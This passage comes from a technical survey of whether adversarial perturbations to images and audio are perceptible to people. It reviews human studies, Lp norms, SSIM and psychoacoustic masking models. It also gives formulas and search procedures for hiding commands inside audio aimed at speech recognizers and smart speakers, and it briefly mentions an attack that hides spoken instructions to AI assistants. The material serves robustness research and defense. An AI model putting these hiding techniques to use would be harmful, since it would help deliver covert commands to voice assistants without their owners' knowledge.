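The best-known attempt to put some of this into one formula for images is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two images x and y through a small window that slides across both:

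$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, σ_xy is the covariance between the two images, and the C's are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

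Unlike any Lp norm, SSIM can distinguish uniform brightening by 8/255 from random noise of ±8/255. With the usual constants, brightening a flat mid-gray area gives an SSIM of 0.998, while the noise gives about 0.48. Over a strong texture with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives 0.99. So SSIM captures some masking, but it doesn't account for viewing distance.

### A test of every norm at once

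*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) tested whether any Lp norm predicts the just noticeable difference. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had.

The hypothesis, stated generously, is that there is some p, the same for all images, and a threshold r for each image, such that a typical viewer notices a change if its Lp size is at least r and misses it otherwise. If that is true, all just noticeable changes to one image must have the same Lp size, whatever they look like.

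The experiment used three 299×299-pixel photographs popular in attack research, showing a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They had to compare it with the original from memory, although they could step back to see the original again. The experiment tested ten directions of change for each photograph. Two were adversarial patterns, one from the fast gradient sign method and one from projected gradient descent. The other eight altered between one and all 268,203 pixel values, as scattered dots, as a box, or around the animal's eyes.

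Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept 42. They excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 on any of four extra trials, in which a sudden burst of noise appeared at step 20.

The eight artificial directions allow a neat test. Each one moves s chosen values by exactly the same amount a, so its size under any Lp norm with p above 0 is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

For every p, two directions that change the same number of values have equal sizes only when their strengths a are equal, so we don't need to know which p is right or where the threshold lies.

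On the cat, Sen and colleagues changed the red channel of 288 pixels, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median noticeable strength was 62 steps of 1/255 for the scattered dots and 37 around the eyes. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments, so no Lp norm fits. (L0 needs a separate argument, but a short one: people's thresholds depended on strength, which L0 ignores.)

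In the panda image, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median strength of 57.5, but at only 31 when the 288 values were all three channels of 96 pixels. They noticed a changed 101×101 box at strength 6, but a change to the entire picture only at 9.5. Under every norm, the larger area should have been easier to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box made it noticeable against the black-and-white fur.

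The medians can also be roughly compared with the usual limits. On the panda, the fast gradient sign pattern became noticeable at an average change of about 4/255 per value, which is RobustBench's L∞ limit for ImageNet. On the macaw, the projected gradient pattern became noticeable at an L2 size of about 4.1, or 2/255 per value if spread evenly, while moving every value toward mid-gray became noticeable at an L2 size of about 17. Stepping back and forth between versions of a picture makes small changes easy to spot, so these thresholds are probably lower than for someone who sees the altered picture alone.

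Sen and colleagues then found that the L3 norm came closest to matching what viewers notice, ahead of SSIM, earth mover's distance (the least total shifting that turns one image's histogram of values into the other's) and the distance between features in the last layer of an image network. Halving the strength of a change offsets altering eight times as many values under L3, and four times as many under L2.

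The network features did worst, possibly because adversarial patterns are built to disturb a network's features, so a distance based on those features exaggerates how visible the patterns are. On the macaw, just noticeable adversarial noise had a median feature distance of 13.6, while just noticeable red dots had 1.8. This does not rule out other network-based metrics. LPIPS, which compares activations at several layers, did better in a later viewing study.

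L3's top ranking is only weak evidence in its favor. To compare measures with different scales, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the distance from the original to a black image, then looked for the measure with the smallest spread. A measure can do well on this test just by making the distances for all faint changes tiny relative to the distance to black. The ranking also depends on three photographs and a particular mix of dots and boxes. The case against Lp norms is much stronger, because one clear mismatch is enough to reject them.

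### When a norm predicts visibility fairly well

An earlier study, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), had looked for mismatches large enough to alter what people see. It distinguished whether a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that all similar-looking pictures are close under the norm, from whether it is sufficient, meaning that all close pictures look similar.

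An altered image can look similar to the original even if the change has a large norm, as slight rotations and shifts show. In two examples with 32×32 thumbnails, such changes had an L∞ norm of at least 0.87, where the maximum is 1.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether keeping a change within a mathematical limit is enough to make it imperceptible. They recruited 399 people and had separate groups label original pictures, ordinary adversarial examples, and pictures altered to mislead people as well as the model, so nobody labeled an altered digit after seeing the original. When the researchers changed about 4% of a digit's pixels to mislead people too, only 3% of answers were correct. They add that this result does not make published adversarial examples visible. The limit allows conspicuous changes, but an attack that isn't designed to produce them may never do so.

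That caveat helps explain why norms look much better in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). The researchers ran six standard gradient attacks at five strengths on twelve ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered images. In a calibrated viewing room, eighteen people saw each altered image to the right of its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen perceptual metrics of image fidelity.

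| Measure | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (best of the fifteen metrics) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD models contrast sensitivity and masking for faint changes and relies more on overall appearance for strong ones. L∞, the norm behind the most common benchmark limits, came last by a wide margin. One likely reason is that some of these attacks change a few values a lot and the rest very little, and L∞ measures only the largest change.

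Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and rate L2 as acceptable but below the fidelity metrics. But in their own results, L2 ties with PSNR for second place among all 18 measures by rank correlation. The two tie because PSNR is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks images of equal size in the same order as L2.

These correlations come from an easy test, because the images ranged from undetectable changes to gross damage, and almost any sensible measure can tell those apart. An attacker needs to know where people start to notice changes, and a high correlation over the full range is little evidence that a measure can predict that point. All six attacks also add noise-like patterns over much of the picture. L2 can rank the strength of one kind of noise quite well and still fail when comparing noise with a box, or changes to a cat's eyes with changes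 to its background.

### Unrestricted attacks seldom pass as untouched photographs

If Lp norms describe perception badly, an attacker might do better without them. Unrestricted attacks set no Lp limit on changes to the input. They recolor a wall or redraw a texture, and their inventors often describe the results as natural or imperceptible. The papers reviewed in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gave little evidence for such claims. Many did not assess image quality, and others relied on automated metrics. Several used human participants but usually left out basics such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

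Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people could spot images altered by six attacks. Three of the attacks change colors and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six targeted an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Participants first had to pass a test for color blindness and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). In all, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

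To support a claim of imperceptibility, researchers need positive evidence that real and altered pictures get nearly equal ratings. The usual statistical test can't provide this because it looks for a difference between two groups, and a failure to find one may only mean that the study was too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes at the outset that the average ratings differ by more than a set tolerance. An attack passes only if the data reject that assumption in both directions. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.2 points because the average rating of untouched photographs varied by about that much across repeated random draws of 50 participants.

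| Attack | Type | Images that fooled the model | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Color | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Color | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Color | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

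All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove that people noticed anything, but these gaps are 5 to 14 times the tolerance. NCF, which recolors parts of the picture with colors typical of the objects shown, fooled the model most often and people least often. AdvPP came closest to passing, but it fooled the model on only 8% of images. It also made people doubt the real photographs, which they rated 0.59, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 in most other sessions.

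The automated scores gave nearly the opposite order. Combined over eight metrics, they ranked NCF best and AdvPP and ACA worst. Even TOPIQ, the most promising metric for single images, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. Such scores alone are very weak evidence that an attack is imperceptible.

Targeting a robust model may have made the edits more visible, since subtler ones might have fooled a weaker model. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many models an image fooled and how natural it looked, but all of these images were made to fool the robust model, so this does not rule out that effect. Participants may also have spotted edits more easily because they knew that some pictures were altered and had just seen examples of typical edits. The study shows that researchers had been calling unrestricted attacks imperceptible without adequate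 evidence, but it does not prove that such attacks are always conspicuous.

### Small changes that sway people

A change that people don't notice may also still affect them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether patterns made to fool neural networks also push people toward the wrong answer. They optimized each pattern against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the picture away from its center, as the eye does. The patterns were visible, with an L∞ size of 32/255, but people with enough time still named the right object.

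The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and had to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned each adversarial pattern upside down before adding it, which keeps its norm the same but breaks its fit with the picture. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern. In another condition, neither option was correct, as when a picture of an airplane appeared in a session about cats and dogs. People were then more likely to choose the animal that the attack targeted, which blurring or loss of detail alone would not explain.

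Several of the same researchers later published effect sizes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial images raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). The participant numbers exactly match those of the 2018 study, so this is probably the same data rather than a replication. Other participants, who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. Some of the original effect may therefore come from patterns that cover up useful parts of the animal.

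Veerabadran and colleagues then dropped the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, say of an omelet, with one version nudged toward "cat" and the other toward a different class. They had to pick the version that looked more like a cat. On other trials, people saw the same kind of pair and had to pick the version that looked more like the other class, so a general preference for the cleaner or sharper version would cancel out.

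People agreed with the network 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four strengths. At 2/255 they agreed on 52% of trials, while a network that had no part in making the images agreed on 85.3%. The human effect at that strength is small but reliable, at about a fifth of the standard deviation between people. By the forced-choice standard, viewers picked up some information from the change, though 52% is far below the 75% that often defines a just noticeable difference.

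Changes generated with adversarially trained networks can affect people much more, because the gradients of these networks tend to produce shapes that people recognize. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested such changes on online participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At an L2 size of 30, or about 20/255 per color value if spread evenly, roughly 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

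Gaziv and colleagues describe this as a weakness in human vision, but it might equally be that the picture now shows a different animal. The effect hardly changed as viewing time rose from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which fits a real change in the picture better than a momentary mistake by viewers. If the animal has changed, a model that keeps the original label is making an invariance error, as with Tramèr and colleagues' digits.

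This does not mean that people generally see what networks see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to a strange image, even for some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People may have been making educated guesses from cues such as color. Such guesses are less likely to explain the evidence from paired versions of one photograph, because both versions share the same obvious cues.

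### The same limit under different tasks

A side-by-side comparison measures whether people can find a difference when they have the original. Judging a single image measures whether it looks suspicious by itself, which also depends on how odd unaltered photographs look. Showing people an image briefly and making them choose a label measures whether the change affects recognition, which it can do even if nobody would call the picture altered.

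Studies disagree about whether changes of 8/255 are visible. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which alters face photographs so that image generators cannot imitate the person, volunteers identified the altered picture 60.8% of the time at that limit. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at spotting weaker changes but much better at spotting stronger ones, and suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, does not describe even its 8/255 changes as imperceptible.

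The answers participants can choose from also affect the results. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine learning background looked at pairs of clean and attacked pictures. They correctly identified the attacked picture 94.5% of the time when an ordinary gradient method had made the altered patch, and 4.2% of the time when the patch came from a method that chose a hard-to-see location and pattern. But participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean. If they had been forced to pick one, guessing would have scored 50%. The 4.2% therefore shows that people saw nothing worth reporting, but it doesn't show that they were unable to tell the pictures apart.

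When people judge single images, the share of altered pictures they flag means little without the share of clean ones they also flag. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, 2025), 127 people rated how much each picture had been altered, with attacks at an L∞ limit of 0.05. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples were more "paranoid". A similar problem affects viewing tests of attacks on commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), for example, people flagged 42% of the pictures altered at 16/255.

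*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaces the norm, a fixed formula, with human judgments of similarity during the search for an adversarial image, and reports that the search needs only a few rounds. The result still depends on what the researchers ask and whether viewers have the original image for comparison.

In all of these tests of whether people notice alterations, participants knew to look for them. A moderator skimming uploaded pictures or a voter glancing at a ballot has no original to compare and usually no reason to look for faint noise. Such people would probably miss more than the participants did.

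## What listeners notice in altered sound

Audio engineers built a model of what people fail to hear so that they could compress recordings. An MP3 encoder estimates which quieter parts of a recording louder sounds will mask, then stores those quieter parts coarsely or drops them. An attacker can use the same estimates to decide where to put a change.

### Peak loudness

Early attacks did without such a model. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer, transcribed them as any sentence they chose. They measured a change δ by its peak loudness relative to the recording x:

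$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| \;-\; 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

This is the L∞ norm, which they borrowed from image research, expressed on a logarithmic scale. They conceded that the measure might be imperfect but expected people not to hear a small enough change.

The attack worked for all 1,000 combinations of recording and target sentence, and the change to the audio averaged −31 dB relative to the recording. At that level, the largest value in the change is about 1/35 of the largest value in the recording. Some recordings needed much larger changes, up to about −15 dB, and hiding a sentence in classical music needed a change of −20 dB on average.

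Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, but people can hear that noise whenever the talking stops. Peak loudness doesn't depend on when a change occurs or at what frequency, so the same hiss gets the same score during a pause as under a loud vowel.

### From a spectrum to a masking threshold

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. The masking threshold is the level below which a quieter sound is inaudible at a given frequency and moment. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) computes this threshold with a simplified version of the model used in audio compression.

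They start by cutting the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds each. A Fourier transform then gives the strength s(k) of each frequency bin k in a window of length N, which they convert to decibels:

$$p(k) = 10\log_{10}\left|\frac{s(k)}{N}\right|^2$$

An audio file doesn't specify the playback volume, so the model shifts all the levels until the loudest bin is at 96 dB.

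Next comes the threshold in quiet, the faintest tone that people can hear when there is no other sound. For a frequency of f hertz, it is approximately

$$A(f) = 3.64\Big(\tfrac{f}{1000}\Big)^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6\left(\frac{f}{1000}-3.3\right)^2} + 10^{-3}\Big(\tfrac{f}{1000}\Big)^4$$

This gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, near where hearing is most sensitive.

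The model then picks out the maskers, the components loud enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, exceed the threshold in quiet, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale follows the ear's own frequency resolution and divides the range from 20 to 16,000 Hz into 24 bands:

$$b(f) = 13\arctan\Big(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\Big) + 3.5\arctan\Big(\big(\tfrac{f}{7500}\big)^2\Big)$$

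Each masker raises the threshold around it. If the masker has level P and lies at b_m on the Bark scale, the threshold it produces at position b is

$$T(b) = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m + \begin{cases} 27\,(b-b_m) & b \le b_m \\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max\{P-40,\,0\}\big)(b-b_m) & b > b_m \end{cases}$$

The part in braces is the spreading function. The threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark toward lower frequencies and more gently toward higher ones, especially for loud maskers, so a loud sound mostly hides sounds at higher frequencies.

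Finally, the model converts all these thresholds from decibels to power, adds them up together with the threshold in quiet, and converts the total back:

$$\theta(k) = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{A(k)/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j(k)/10}\Big)$$

Suppose a recording consists of one loud tone at 1,000 Hz, which the model places at 96 dB. An attacker adds a second tone 31 dB below it, at 65 dB, either 200 Hz lower or 200 Hz higher. (These figures leave out a small smoothing step.)

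| | Added tone at 800 Hz | Added tone at 1,200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the loud tone | 1.37 Bark below | 1.19 Bark above |
| Masking threshold | 51 dB | 80 dB |
| Level of the added tone | 65 dB | 65 dB |
| Predicted result | Audible, 14 dB over | Hidden, 15 dB under |

Carlini and Wagner's measure is −31 dB in both cases. The L2 norm can't separate the two tones either, because they are equally strong.

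The prediction depends on the assumed volume. If someone plays the same recording with the loud tone at 60 dB, about the level of conversation, the added tone at 1,200 Hz drops to 29 dB. The masking threshold there drops by more, to 28 dB, because the spreading function is steeper for quieter maskers. The added tone was 15 dB below the threshold and is now at the edge of audibility. The model is cautious in another respect, because Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, although noise-like sounds mask more.

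### Attacks that aim below the threshold

Two groups built attacks on this idea at about the same time. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source recognizer. They took the thresholds H from the MP3 model and, at each step of the search, compared them with the level D of the change so far, at every time t and frequency k:

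$$\text{headroom}(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

They set negative headroom to zero, rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplied the gradient by the result and by a second factor based on H alone. The search therefore makes its largest changes where there is the most headroom, and stops adding sound where there is none left. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

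The tolerance λ lets the change exceed the threshold by some number of decibels, and the attack's success depended heavily on it. After 500 steps on speech, the word error rate of Kaldi's output, measured against the attacker's sentence, was 2% without thresholds, 11% with λ at 40 dB, and 138% with λ at zero. (Extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.) Running the attack longer helped, and with up to 5,000 steps it failed on at most 9 of 100 attempts at each of the three settings tested.

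A tolerance of 40 dB is very large, though. By the thresholds in the worked example, even 20 dB would let the added tone at 1,200 Hz reach 100 dB, louder than the tone meant to hide it. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same range, from 0 to 40 dB, and adds an L2 limit. An attack "based on a hearing model" may therefore be much louder than what the model predicts people will miss.

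Qin and colleagues left the gradient alone and added a penalty to the attacker's loss:

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\big\}$$

Here y is the attacker's sentence, the first term is low when the recognizer outputs y, and p̄_δ is the level of the change on the same scale as the recording. Only energy above the threshold adds to the sum. In the worked example, the tone at 800 Hz adds 14, while the attacker could make the tone at 1,200 Hz another 15 dB stronger without adding to the sum.

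Minimizing both terms from the start didn't work well. A search with no limit on size can produce very large changes, which are hard to bring below the threshold while still fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. The first leaves out the audibility penalty and looks for a small change under an L∞ limit, much as Carlini and Wagner did, tightening the limit each time it succeeds. The second starts from that change, removes the limit and adds the penalty, raising its weight α while the attack works and lowering it when the attack fails. The norm still helps the attacker find a good starting point, though it no longer defines which changes are allowed.

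The attack made Lingvo, a leading recognizer at the time, produce the attacker's sentence for all 1,000 recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

### What people heard

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 listeners in a soundproofed room to type out what they heard. The listeners got 12.59% of words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. This shows that the hidden sentences were unintelligible, which is easier to achieve than making the changes inaudible. When 27 other listeners rated the sound quality of altered recordings alongside the original, they usually rated the original higher. They also rated recordings altered using the hearing thresholds clearly above those altered without them. One altered clip of birdsong came close to passing as unaltered.

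Qin and colleagues tested audibility more directly. They recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed check questions, and gave each person one of three tasks. In the table, "hidden" means their own attack and "norm-limited" means Carlini and Wagner's.

| Listeners' answers | Clean clip | Hidden | Norm-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the clean clip over this one | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |
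| Called this clip identical to the clean one | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The hearing model made a large difference. The norm-limited attack had been known for making mathematically small changes, but people heard noise in its audio two thirds of the time, even without the original to compare it with.

Listeners could sometimes hear the hidden attack. Qin and colleagues found no significant difference between 19% and 23%, but that is weaker evidence than an equivalence test like Fazlija and colleagues' would give. In the side-by-side task, listeners were correct 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't hear the difference, they heard it in about a third of the pairs. By the vision scientists' usual standard of 75% correct, the average hidden change is still below the just noticeable difference, while the norm-limited change is above it.

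These conditions were demanding for the attacker because listeners wore headphones, could replay the clips and heard 20 examples in a row. Listeners got about three percentage points better at spotting altered clips in the second half.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) got a less favorable result in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, using a more detailed hearing model that distinguishes tones from noise-like maskers. They asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge clips from four attacks, two of which were also trained to keep working when played aloud in a room.

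| Attack | Signal-to-noise ratio | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 90% |
| L2 norm | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% |
| Hearing model | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% |
| L2 norm, trained for rooms | 15.6 dB | 2% | Not asked |
| Hearing model, trained for rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% |

The second and third rows are strong evidence that norms are a poor measure of audibility. Relative to the recording, the changes made with the hearing model had roughly 37 times as much energy as those made with the norm, yet people judged the resulting audio clean more than twice as often.

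But 36% is far below the 82% for untouched clips, whereas Qin and colleagues' listeners hardly distinguished altered clips from untouched ones. Ettenhofer and colleagues searched in a single stage, without first looking for a small change, so they may have had far more energy to hide. Their survey also showed a small picture of each clip's waveform, where changes that strong might be visible. The two studies also used different recognizers, questions and listeners, so there is no way to tell which difference mattered most.

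In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), a larger study of music, 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The researchers compared the ratings with existing audio metrics and concluded that they needed a new metric trained on human judgments.

### What a room does to a hidden change

All the successes so far came from feeding the altered file straight into the recognizer. A smart speaker hears sound that has traveled through a room, where walls and furniture add many delayed and filtered copies. Engineers describe this with a room impulse response r, the sound that a microphone would record after a single sharp click. The microphone then receives

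$$(x+\delta) * r$$

where * stands for convolution, which adds up all the echoes.

Qin and colleagues argue that a change listeners can't hear in a recording should stay mostly inaudible when the recording is played in a room, because the room filters the recording and the change in the same way. But when they simulated playback in rooms, both Carlini and Wagner's attack and their own inaudible version had a success rate of 0%.

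To make an attack survive, they had the search minimize the average loss over many simulated rooms:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\ell_{\text{net}}\big(f((x+\delta)*r),\,y\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

This version succeeded in about 63% of trials in simulated rooms that it hadn't met during the search. Adding the hearing penalty lowered the rate to about 50%. And the penalty no longer hid the change: 83% of listeners' answers reported noise, compared with 100% without the penalty and 6% for clean clips. Offered a choice, listeners picked the clean clip 89% of the time. (Clean clips scored 19% in the earlier study. Qin and colleagues suspect that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner, so the 83% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%.)

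The conflict probably arises because a hidden change relies on a precise pattern of faint components, which echoes disturb. Making the pattern stronger helps it survive but also makes it easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner had found the same tradeoff with milder disturbances. Their added sound had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand a little random noise, and about 15 dB louder to withstand MP3 compression, which discards much of what people can't hear. *Dompteur* (2021) bases a defense on this tradeoff, using the hearing model to force attacks into the audible range.

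### Attacks through real loudspeakers

Success in simulated rooms was a poor guide to success in a real one. Ettenhofer and colleagues trained a norm-based attack on simulated rooms and got "Please open the door" transcribed correctly in 86% of simulated trials. In a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimeters from the microphone, neither this attack nor any of their others ever worked, though the recognizer sometimes picked up single words. They suspect the simulation left out the distortions of the loudspeaker and microphone. When they narrowed the simulated echoes to match the office, the success rate rose to 8.4%, and two of the 50 clips worked every time.

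Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) had more success in *IMPERIO*. They made 20 attack clips per setting, played each usable clip five times in a laboratory room about three meters from the microphone, and counted the clips that Kaldi transcribed exactly as the attacker wanted. When the search simulated short or medium echoes, 5 of 20 clips worked without hearing thresholds and none worked with them. With the longest echoes, 2 of 20 worked either way, but the average word error rate was 33% without thresholds and 70% with them.

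Two working clips in 20 may be enough for an attacker, who can prepare a batch, test them, and use only the best. One clip from the same study worked from outside an office with the door open. In the setting where the thresholds left two working clips, the added sound carried more than a quarter of the recording's power on average. Some of that sound would be masked, but Schönherr and colleagues didn't run a listening test for these attacks, so nobody knows how much of it people would have noticed.

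The evidence on which recordings to use is also mixed. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues recommended hiding attacks in music or birdsong, because speech needs larger changes. But when attacks made without hearing thresholds were played through a loudspeaker, speech worked best, with 5 of 20 clips succeeding, against one for music and none for birdsong. Results from the two loudspeaker studies also differ on whether knowing the room helps. Matching the simulation to the room helped Ettenhofer and colleagues, but in the 2020 tests on speech, attacks built for rooms in general did better than those tailored to a specific room.

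Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, reversed the method. They first made a noisy attack that carried over to recognizers they had no access to, then used the hearing model to search for music that would cover it. They played the result through a household speaker 15 centimeters from a phone and sent the recordings to three commercial Chinese speech services, which transcribed about 61% of the commands' characters correctly. This is a share of characters, not of complete commands, and the commands were only two to four words long. Three of 10 volunteers understood the command on a second hearing without the music, and none did with it. Xu and colleagues thus used the hearing model to hide the words under music that everyone could hear.

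### When the hearing model describes a feasible attack

The hearing model fits best when the altered recording reaches the machine as a file, such as a song uploaded to a platform that screens for AI-generated vocals. The attacker can then control every sample and choose a recording with plenty of sound to mask the changes. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) attacks detectors of AI-generated singing by confining its changes to loud frequency bands. In its listening test, 20 people with a musical background judged 300 clips over loudspeakers and headphones, both alone and against the original. Such attacks used to need white-box access, but this one doesn't. A platform that compresses uploads could still spoil a change that depends on inaudible detail.

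The evidence for inaudible attacks is much weaker when the audio is played through a loudspeaker. Schönherr and colleagues used hearing thresholds and got a few clips to work in a real room, but didn't test whether people heard the changes. Ettenhofer and colleagues tested whether their attacks worked in a room and whether people heard the changes, and failed at both. Researchers are still trying to make such attacks inaudible. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) puts a masking penalty in the loss and plays the result from a portable speaker to a laptop. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) tests in harder places, with recordings made on a busy Hollywood street on a Friday evening and in a parked car, though the microphone was only 18 inches from the loudspeaker.

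An attack played in a room may work even if people hear it, as long as they ignore it or don't understand it. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) relied on this in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They played each of six attack clips to 25 people and asked which of eight phrases it contained. For five of the clips, only one or two people chose correctly, compared with about three expected from guessing. Yakura and Sakuma describe the clips as sounding like "mere noise" and as almost unnoticeable, but their test supports only the first description. Qin and colleagues point out that one of the changes was louder than the original recording.

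Recent studies have begun to test these looser goals directly. *GhostPrefix* (2026) mixed its attack sounds with traffic, alarms and door knocks, and told 20 listeners that all the sounds were ordinary recordings. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which hides spoken instructions to AI assistants behind the user's own speech, separately measures how often people notice the extra voice and how often they understand it.

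## Defenses that discard what people cannot hear

A hidden attack works because the recognizer picks up sounds that people miss. If the recognizer discarded those sounds, an attacker would have to make changes that people can hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues used this idea to build *Dompteur*, a version of Kaldi. Some of them had built the earlier hidden attack on Kaldi.

Most defenses are designed to stop every attack within a distance limit. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that a real attacker doesn't have to stay within any such limit, because he can always replace the recording with a plain spoken command. A recognizer that rejected this command would also have to reject its owner's commands. They therefore let the attacker add any amount of sound, and aim to make every successful attack clearly audible.

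### Filtering by hearing threshold

Dompteur compares the recording's level S at each moment n and frequency k with the masking threshold H at the same point:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter then multiplies the recording by M, which silences every cell marked 0. With the margin Φ at 0 dB, it deletes the sounds that the hearing model predicts people cannot hear. In the earlier example of a loud tone at 1,000 Hz, it would delete the inaudible tone at 1,200 Hz and keep the audible one at 800 Hz. With a positive Φ, it also deletes some audible sound. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which carry little speech information.

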